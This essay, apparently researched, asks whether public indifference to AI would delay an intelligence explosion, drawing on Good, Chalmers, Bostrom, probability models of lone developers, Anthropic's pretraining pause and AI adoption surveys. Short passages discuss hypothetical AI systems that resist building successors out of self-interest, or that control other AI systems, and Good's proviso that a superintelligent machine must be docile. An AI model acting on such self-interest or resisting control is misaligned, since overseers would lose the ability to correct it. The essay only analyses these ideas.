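# Would public indifference to advanced AI delay an intelligence explosion?

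## The claim that indifference causes delay, and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of AI systems that occurs because they build more capable successors, which then do the same work better. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether this is possible, how fast it would run and when it might begin. Most of that argument is about computing speed, algorithms and the limits of intelligence, but some writers also hold that the explosion will come later if most people neither seek out advanced AI nor care much whether anyone builds it.

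The question has become more practical. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists ways AI already contributes to AI research, including finding better training algorithms, writing code for new systems and running experiments. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that AI systems able to build and improve their successors may arrive sooner than expected (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

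### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to make another invention, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the passage with its proviso and includes Good's forecast that, more probably than not, someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

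Good assumed that people would be willing to build the machine. He believed that mankind's survival depended on building it early. Three years before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed that it would arrive in 1978, at a very high cost that he still called "cheap at the price". The only reluctance he considered there was that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

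### Chalmers's argument and its escape clause

The philosopher David Chalmers made room for human reluctance when he turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010), "singularity" being his word for the intelligence explosion. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline, the argument runs:

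1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. For the second premise, he relied on "extendible methods", which people can easily improve. If machine learning produces a human-level system, a better learning algorithm or longer training should soon produce a system above that level.

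The third premise expresses Good's idea. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin. It can then design a system that exceeds it by at least the same margin, that system can do the same, and after enough steps the sequence reaches AI++. This works only if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial one in the argument.

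Chalmers used loose timescales: "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. These figures were deliberately cautious, so his conclusion would still hold if public indifference delayed AI by twenty years.

All four lines include the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using the capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. The term does not cover everything that might stop an explosion, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. If greater intelligence were impossible, for instance, that would not count as a defeater, because the capacity itself would be missing and the argument would fail.

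### Where Chalmers placed a lack of will

Chalmers summed up the conditions for an intelligence explosion as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". Some ability must amplify itself, other abilities that people care about must increase with it, and someone must put the ability to use. Each condition can fail, so there are three kinds of obstacles.

Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might already be near an upper limit, or people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. Returns might also diminish. Chalmers gave the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain. If the gains keep halving, they add up to only about a fifth, no matter how many generations follow. Correlation obstacles would keep the explosion narrow, so programming ability might increase greatly while the ability to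 solve scientific or social problems barely improved. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, and Chalmers was inclined to think they were the most serious of the three.

Chalmers divided defeaters in turn on the principle that someone who can do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters arise from a lack of motivation to continue or a desire to stop. He thought these were the most likely defeaters, but said it was far from obvious that any defeater would arise.

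Chalmers named two motivational obstacles, disinclination and active prevention. Disinclination is a lack of will to create more capable AI among those who could create it. Chalmers thought it possible that "most humans will be disinclined to create AI or AI+" as an intelligence explosion draws closer. AI+ systems might be disinclined too, either because people design them that way or because they judge that successors would not serve their interests. Active prevention means stopping others, perhaps by legal, financial or military means, and Chalmers doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. A ban has to be enforced against people who still want to build AI, which is unnecessary if nobody wants to. Either obstacle could arise before AI, between AI and AI+, or later, although a single AI+ that greatly valued creating its successors might be enough to overcome them.

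Chalmers came closest to naming indifference two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he described motivational defeaters as "disinterest or deciding not to create successor systems". Disinterest, unlike a decision, doesn't require anyone to consider building such systems and reject the idea, only that nobody pursues it.

### What other writers made of disinclination

In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted Chalmers's scheme but did not keep his distinction between disinclination and active prevention. They listed both under disinclination, as one of the "speed bumps" on the way to AI, and reported that Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter considered it the most likely one. Hutter expressed this view in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), even though Chalmers counted him among the four or so commentators who wholeheartedly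 thought a singularity likely. Calling disinclination a speed bump implies that it affects when AI arrives more than whether it does.

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, focused more on prevention. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) starts from Chalmers's view that motivational defeaters are the most likely reason a singularity would not happen in the next few centuries. Goertzel then explores one way this could happen, in which people build a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers to hold back anything more intelligent, either permanently or until they understand the process better. This delay would be intentional, and people would have to be very concerned about AI to build such a system, so the proposal doesn't support the idea that indifference would have a similar effect.

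Muehlhauser had earlier distinguished disinclination from prevention in a draft of his book *Ethics and Superintelligence*. He defined disinclination as a lack of interest in developing AI of human-level general intelligence, and he thought it unlikely to last because people are enormously curious and such a system could bring its creators great power. In discussing prevention, he pointed to nuclear weapons, which humanity kept making more powerful even after seeing what they could do.

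This argument is reasonable, but it concerns the long term. Muehlhauser allowed 150 years for human-level AI to appear, so his conclusion could hold even if curiosity lapsed for a decade or two. He also relies on two motives that belong to AI's builders. A researcher may be curious about how to make a machine think, and a company or state may want the power that machine would confer, but the typical customer feels neither motive and has no use for the product. Whether the builders can continue despite public indifference depends on what they need from everyone else.

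### From creators to customers and voters

The claim about public indifference differs from its source, because Chalmers wrote about people being unwilling to create AI. Very few people create AI, and most of those who might be indifferent to it are customers, employees and voters, who influence the laboratories only indirectly. Even if customers don't buy subscriptions, the people at the frontier developers (the organisations able to train models at or near the highest current level of ability) may be as eager as ever to build AI.

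In Chalmers's terms, such a customer would produce a situational defeater, because the developer would still be motivated but would lack the money. Chalmers said little about this case. He noted that most feedback loops in nature run down because they lack resources such as energy, then argued that foreseeable energy supplies would suffice for many generations of AI+ and that AI+ systems would probably find further ways to exploit energy. He added that something similar applies to "financial resources and other social resources". That is a fair point about the later stages, when very capable systems could perhaps earn enough to fund themselves. It is weaker for the period before AI+ exists, when people still have to pay for the work, and most of any delay from public indifference would have to occur in that period.

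"Indifference" also covers several attitudes that need not occur together. People or firms may see no reason to pay for AI, which reduces the developer's revenue. Less visibly, people may use AI but not its more capable features. If many people open a chatbot every day to reword emails but never give it a hard problem, the developer can have plenty of users, few of whom would notice a better model or pay more for it. The developer also learns little about how its systems handle difficult work.

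People can also be politically indifferent. Voters may have opinions about AI but give them no weight when they vote, even if they pay for AI every month. This could either delay or hasten an intelligence explosion, since voters who don't press for public spending on AI don't press for limits on it either. Finally, few researchers or investors may be interested. This kind of indifference involves far fewer people than the others and is closest to what Chalmers meant by disinclination. It can occur even when the public is enthusiastic, as when customers like a product that scientists consider a dead end.

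These attitudes all differ from opposition, which may lead people to campaign, sue or vote for a ban. An indifferent person does nothing, so any delay must come from the lack of something that person would otherwise have contributed.

The claim therefore holds only if three conditions are met. Indifference must reduce some input to AI progress, such as money, computing power, user feedback or skilled people. Progress must slow when that input falls. And nothing else may replace what is lost. For example, a fall in subscriptions leads to delay if the developer responds by cutting its research compute (the computing power it spends on experiments and training models rather than on serving customers) and research slows as a result. The second condition fails if research was limited by a shortage of good ideas instead. The third fails if investors or a government make up the lost revenue. Even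 strong evidence that people are indifferent does not by itself establish any of these conditions.

### No explosion, a later start or a slower course

"Delay" can refer to different outcomes. There may be no explosion at all, which would happen if Chalmers's defeaters lasted. Even then, AI systems might speed up research by a fixed multiple, or produce gains that soon fizzle out; Ord treats both as possible results of AI improving AI, distinct from explosive growth. The explosion may also start later but run as it would have otherwise. Or it may start on time but run more slowly, because each round of improvement takes longer or achieves less.

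A model that Ord discusses, which recent writers have adapted from the economics of growth, helps to separate these cases. Let *A* stand for the efficiency with which AI systems turn computing power into research work, and *C* for the computing power that goes into improving them. Then *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

where *δ* is the productivity of each unit of research labour. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort: twice the labour yields less than twice the progress. The term *β* allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the whole exponent on *A* is greater than 1, growth is explosive, and the curve heads for a vertical line at a finite date. Ord does not expect any real process to follow the curve all the way. Some limit would intervene first.

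Suppose that public indifference halves computing power, *C*, and that *C* then stays constant. The exponent on *A* does not change, so in this model growth that would have been explosive remains explosive, but it takes 2<sup>*λ*</sup> times as long to reach the vertical line. The wait doubles if *λ* is 1 and lengthens by about 41% if *λ* is one half.

The result depends on generous assumptions. The equation describes growing efficiency, rather than the growing intelligence Good had in mind. It also applies only once AI does all the research, so it leaves out the earlier years, when human researchers still do much of the work and a shortage of money or staff could delay the start.

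Ord focuses mainly on the generation time, which the equation leaves out. This is the time it takes to go around the loop once, from one system to its improved successor. He shows that growth towards a vertical line is impossible unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round had to include, say, three months of use by ordinary customers, the curve could be very steep but never become vertical, however large the improvement in each round.

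## Whether one developer is enough

A natural objection to the claim that public indifference would delay an intelligence explosion is that an explosion needs only one willing party, so it hardly matters how many others lose interest. That party might be an AI system, a single company, or one of two rival states that are both afraid to stop. Each version of the argument rests on different assumptions and applies at a different time, so one can fail while another holds. They all give better support for the claim that an explosion will happen than for any claim about when.

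### A single AI+ that values greater AI

Chalmers thought a single AI+ of this kind might well be able to overcome motivational defeaters if it were the first AI+. If it came later, other AI+ systems might control it and block the path to AI++. He did not take the question further because it depends on the motivations and abilities of future systems, which are difficult to predict.

Even if the condition holds, the argument covers only the step from AI+ to AI++. The motivation of an AI+ can't help a developer that runs out of money before the first one exists.

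### One willing company, or two rival states

The argument applies at an earlier stage if the willing party is human. Suppose customers lose interest and most companies give up on advanced AI, but the founders of one company still believe in it and continue. This is plausible enough, given the curiosity and desire for power that Muehlhauser described. Whether they could afford to is a separate question.

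Rivalry between countries is a reason to expect that somebody will stay willing to build advanced AI. In a footnote, Chalmers recalled discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the US government might try to prevent AI because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build AI first. One conversation is weak evidence, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, now reasons similarly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

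Rivalry can keep states developing AI without much public enthusiasm, because governments can pay for research out of taxes. But a race can't start until someone thinks advanced AI is worth having. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel predicted such a race in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They expected governments to spare no effort once a working prototype came close to the level at which an explosion seemed possible, and they compared this effort to Project Apollo. In their account, the race starts only after the prototype exists, so it can't explain how the prototype was built. Rivalry also doesn't determine how fast developers go. Amodei rejects a pause, but he argues in the same essay that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely.

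### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an argument that doesn't depend on any particular developer. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If superintelligence is possible, it is presumably one of these capabilities.

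The conjecture relies on neglected technologies becoming easier to develop. Even if nobody funds a technology for decades, researchers in other fields still improve their instruments and their understanding of the world. Eventually they may find another route to the same capability, or the neglected route may become so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. Research priorities would then affect when people obtain each capability but not which ones they eventually obtain.

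Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. Permanent indifference to AI would be an example of the second.

Temporary indifference is compatible with the conjecture, which has no deadline. Bostrom acknowledged that research funding can bring a capability forward. He also observed that a traveller's position after one hour may be hard to predict even if she will certainly have arrived after five. Someone could accept the conjecture and still expect public indifference to delay AI by fifty years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, similarly believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence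 but can slow it down, and they propose delaying it until 2040.

Some technologies seem to have remained undeveloped although people could have pursued them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed several in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), including human cloning, the genetic modification of people and geoengineering. She pointed out that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. A scientist in China did edit the genes of human embryos that became babies, but the authorities imprisoned him, so in that case one willing person was not enough to get the technology developed.

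Grace's examples count against the idea that competition always produces a determined developer. They are weaker evidence about indifference, because much of the restraint came from moral objections, professional rules and laws. They also cover only a few decades, too short a time to refute a conjecture about the long run.

### The chance that somebody proceeds

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) model mathematically how one party can be enough. Any agent in a group can take a step that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if the step would do good overall, but judges its value with some random error. The most optimistic agent therefore decides the outcome, whatever the others conclude.

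Suppose the step would do one unit of harm and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. A lone agent would wrongly proceed about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one proceeds is about 50%. None of them is selfish or biased towards action, so the increase comes entirely from the number of agents.

If each of *N* agents proceeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance that at least one proceeds is therefore

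1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Bostrom and his co-authors were concerned with mistaken judgements about the common good. An indifferent company may instead hold back because it sees no reason to bother, but the formula applies whatever the reason. Suppose 100 organisations could try to build self-improving AI and each has a 2% chance of trying. The chance that at least one tries is about 87%. If general indifference reduces each organisation's chance to 0.2%, the overall chance falls to about 18%.

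Indifference can therefore matter even when there are many possible developers. If all of them are only slightly interested, a change in the general mood can decide whether any of them tries. But if one more organisation is certain to try, the chance that at least one tries is 100%, however little the other hundred care. If that organisation has only an even chance of trying, the overall chance is about 59%. So anyone who argues that one developer is enough needs a reason to believe that a particular developer is committed, and can't rely only on how many developers there are.

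The formula also holds only if organisations decide independently. AI developers read the same research and often seek money from the same investors, so a loss of interest could affect many of them at once. Suppose there is an even chance that interest collapses and none of the 100 organisations tries, and an even chance that interest holds up and each has an independent 4% chance of trying. The average for each organisation is still 2%, but the chance that at least one tries falls from 87% to about 49%.

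Organisations may also respond to one another, which could make each of them more or less likely to proceed. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents become less willing to act alone when others could take the same step. In one version of their model, an agent in a group of four should proceed only if the step appears to be worth at least one unit, rather than anything above zero. The people Chalmers met at West Point instead concluded that holding back would only let someone else build it first.

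### How long the wait would be

Suppose ten independent developers are trying to build self-improving AI, and each succeeds at a constant rate of 5% a year. Their combined rate is 50% a year, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.5, or two years. If nine give up, the expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years.

The remaining developer has a more than 99% chance of succeeding within a century, but only about a 22% chance of succeeding within five years, compared with about 92% for all ten together. One developer is enough for AI to arrive in this example, but losing the other nine delays it by 18 years on average. If only one of the ten gives up, the average delay is less than three months.

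A constant rate leaves out learning. A developer that fails this year should know more next year and may have better computers, so its chances should improve. The lone developer might also hire people from the nine that gave up. If this doubled its rate to 10% a year, the expected wait would fall to ten years. But it could no longer borrow ideas from nine active competitors, and its original 5% may have depended on doing so.

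The example also treats success as a matter of chance, so that any developer may succeed at any time. Real developers may instead be making the same advances, some sooner than others. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader dropped out and the others kept their pace, the delay would be roughly the gap between the leader and the next company. If all the US companies dropped out, the delay might be 6 to 12 months.

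The other developers might slow down too, though. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use in training their own, and worse algorithms and models to steal. So if the leading developers lost interest, their followers could be delayed even if they were as determined as ever.

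### What one developer needs from everyone else

In 1859 Thomas Austin introduced a dozen or two English rabbits to Australia, where they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of unilateral action. Many people could have done the same, because it took little money or skill. Far fewer can afford to train a frontier AI system, and *N* in the formula counts only those who can. If there are five such companies and each has a 2% chance of trying to build self-improving AI, the chance that at least one tries is under 10%.

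Loosemore and Goertzel also doubted the "Bruce Wayne" scenario, their name for a lone inventor building the first human-level AI. They argued that technological progress increasingly depends on rapid communication among many people, so a single inventor would be unlikely to outpace whole teams. They also thought a team was unlikely to keep such a long and difficult project secret.

Yet they didn't expect a lack of interest to last. They wrote when investment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was noticeably weak. They considered whether it might stay too weak for anyone ever to build a convincing prototype, but judged this "permanent winter" to be "too unstable to be believable". They expected an investment boom like the one that drove the growth of the internet in the late 1990s. They also thought that advances in computing,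 neuroscience and other fields would keep reducing the investment needed. They acknowledged that their opinion was biased because they were AGI researchers.

The boom came, but the cost of competing at the frontier has risen enormously since 2011, because developers have used each gain in efficiency to attempt something larger. A patient developer could still benefit from falling costs by aiming for a fixed level of ability instead of trying to stay ahead. One estimate, from a reader's comment on the online essay *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every 16 months. If that continued and nothing else changed, computing that costs $1 billion now would cost about $5.5 million in ten years. A small effort might then eventually suffice, as Bostrom suggested. But researchers have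 to find these savings, so costs would probably fall more slowly if most of them left the field.

The essay argues that people's commitment determines the pace, because progress happens only when dedicated people have time to work on a problem, and more people make it faster. Its author thought AGI almost inevitable and was trying to construct the best argument for the other side. The author suggests that halving AI funding could move AGI from 2030 to 2060, but gives no calculation. Counting from 2021, when the essay was written, that would make the wait more than four times as long. In the growth equation that Ord discusses, halving computing power at most doubles the wait once AI does all the research. The rest of such a delay would have to come from the earlier period, when people still do the work.

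In a reply to Chalmers, the economist Robin Hanson argued that curing diseases or advancing science depends on the total capacity of a civilisation, not that of an isolated individual. He described a long acceleration in growth, in which the population doubled roughly every hundred thousand years when people were foragers and every thousand years when they farmed, and the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years over the last century. If these trends continue, he expects superintelligence within a few centuries without any further assumptions.

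Hanson's argument supports the view that advanced AI will eventually arrive, since the growth trends he describes have continued for thousands of years without most people aiming at AI. It gives little support to the view that one developer working alone would be enough, because that growth comes from innovations across the whole economy.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding applies similar reasoning to companies. Even the largest technology companies, he writes, are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses powerful computers to design better microprocessors that then make its computers more powerful. Despite this form of self-improvement, Intel's growth slowed as the company became larger. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, shortages of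 hardware and energy would soon limit them.

A developer can buy chips and electricity from people who have no interest in AI, so depending on suppliers need not cause any delay while the developer has money. This dependence matters more if the market is too small to give suppliers a reason to improve their products or build new factories. The unilateralist's curse then works in reverse, because the developer needs every supplier to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues point out that any one party can spoil the result in such cases. For instance, if a developer needs five suppliers and each has an independent 90% chance of delivering, the chance that all five deliver is about 59%.

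### If advanced AI turned out to be cheap

A much cheaper way to build advanced AI would reduce most of these difficulties. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that one exists. He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm that works more like the human brain. He doesn't expect large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ever to reach it.

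Byrnes's main evidence is the brain's cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and the same design has allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Based on his view of how the brain computes, he guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one consumer gaming graphics chip. He thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models.

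On this view, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known and developed. If 10,000 of them each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63%. General indifference would have to be extremely deep to keep all of them from trying.

Someone would still have to discover the algorithm. Byrnes thinks progress depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, and he doubts that existing public campaigns against AGI will discourage them. The campaigns focus on language models, which many of these researchers also dislike. Public indifference to chatbots would presumably discourage them even less, because their experiments don't depend on chatbot subscriptions.

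The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that a few people can find it soon. Byrnes notes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for it without success, and he puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away while stressing his uncertainty. If the search needs a large, well-funded field, indifference could still delay the discovery. His scenario also differs from Good's. Byrnes expects a sudden jump to superintelligence even if AI systems don't improve themselves, because human researchers could write the decisive algorithm. One small group might then create superintelligence without an intelligence explosion.

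### A developer that held back for six weeks

In late 2026 Anthropic chose to delay training its next model while its competitors continued. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would not start until at least January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the delay is at least six weeks and is mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

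The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities, with a median delay of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The six weeks apply to one pretraining run, and Anthropic's other research and development continues. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had reached a natural break between training runs, in which case the delay could be even smaller.

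Competitors are another reason to expect a small effect. In the example of ten equal developers, if one stopped all its work for six weeks, the expected arrival date would move by about a tenth of that time, or roughly four days. This is close to Lifland's figure only by coincidence, since his estimate is for a company that keeps working. A developer that holds back briefly can lose little of its own progress and also have little effect on its competitors' progress.

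Restrictions that apply to every new model have a larger effect. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. This wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but Lifland predicts that if the company repeated it with each new model throughout the period of rapid improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

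Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

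If falling demand led one developer to postpone one training run, that might therefore delay the arrival date by only days. These estimates are much less informative about a developer that loses all its research funding, because Anthropic remained willing and able to continue.

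## How widely and how intensively people use AI

Most working-age American adults now use AI, so the public isn't indifferent to it in the sense of ignoring it. But most users spend only a small part of their working time using it, few pay for it, and fewer still use the most capable products. This light use could come from a lack of interest, the limits of the models, or workplaces that are slow to change.

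### Individual users

OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). Growth has been fast, but slower than OpenAI planned. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company had aimed to reach one billion by the end of 2025 but was only about to do so in late July 2026.

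Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In December 2026 ChatGPT passed 100 million paying subscribers, about one for every twelve weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI had announced more than 50 million in February, but that figure left out business plans, so the number of subscribers has not necessarily doubled. Even fewer people use OpenAI's products for longer pieces of work. ChatGPT Work and the programming agent Codex had over 35 million weekly users in September, equivalent to about 3% of ChatGPT's total.

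The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure what share of the population uses AI, which company figures can't show, through the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, and the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%.

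Other polls give similar totals. Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots* describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% a year earlier. In February 2026, Gallup asked 23,717 employed adults how often they used AI in their jobs. Half said they used it at least a few times a year, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Only 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily.

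FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that, in the economists' survey, the share of all work hours involving AI rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Over about the same period, the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the hours by the users suggests that a weekly user spent about 15% of working time with AI at the start and 16% at the end. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from new users. Longstanding users may have increased their use by more than this average suggests, because new users probably use AI less at first.

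Workers estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours. That is a little under an hour in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job.

It is unclear whether use kept growing over the summer. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same surveys, gives slightly lower figures for August 2026: 60.8% of adults, 40.5% of workers and 5.3% of work hours. But Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, in polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with Ipsos. Both results could be right if most of the increase happened outside work, because few people work six days a week.

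### Firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses, a sixth of a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. About 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that had at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the series, shows it rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

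Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% of the smallest firms.

Surveys outside the United States are harder to compare. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of workers and firms, and found large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe,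 and among European countries.

More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure appears to be based on spending by customers of Ramp, a financial technology company, who may differ from American businesses in general.

### Why survey results differ

One serious survey put AI adoption in American business at 18% at the end of 2025, and another put it at 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three sources from nearly the same weeks: the Census Bureau's survey, the Real-Time Population Survey, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) adds a fourth figure by weighting the Bureau's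 results by the number of people each firm employs.

| Survey | What the percentage counts | Kind of use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms, all counted equally | AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for the job | November 2025 | 41% |
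| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment | Large language models | November 2025 | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment | Any AI | November 2025 | 78% |

Weighting firms by employment matters because most firms are tiny, but most people work for large ones. Suppose a town has nine shops with five employees each and one factory with 455. If only the factory uses AI, 10% of the town's firms use it, but 91% of its workers work for a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs.

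Allen thought such differences in samples and units were probably the main reason for the spread, but they can't be the whole reason. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the result from 18% to 32%, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest figures.

The Census result also looks too low compared with the survey of workers. A firm should count as using AI if any of its workers use it on the job, so the weighted share of firms should be at least as high as the share of workers, but it is nine points lower. Some firms must have answered "no" even though their employees use AI. Allen suggests that respondents to the Census survey may take the question to mean substantial use, and notes that about a tenth of them answer "don't know". Executives may instead overstate AI use if they feel pressure to report that their firm is keeping up.

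The results depend most on how surveys count light users. Gallup's total includes someone who asks a chatbot to reword a letter three or four times a year, but a count of people who used AI last week will usually miss them. Estimates of daily or weekly use are therefore more informative than a single adoption rate.

### The dip of late 2025

In November 2025 business use of AI seemed to be falling. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* estimated from Census data that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had dropped by one percentage point to 11%, with the sharpest fall at firms with more than 250 employees. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46% in June. In Bick's survey, daily use at work rose only slightly in a year, from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults.

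The Economist offered several explanations. Firms might have been postponing investment while the economy was uncertain, or middle managers might have been quietly closing projects they had set up to please their superiors. Users might also have found the returns disappointing. In a poll of executives by the consultancy Deloitte and a research centre at Hong Kong University, 45% said returns from AI projects were lower than they had expected, and 10% said they were higher.

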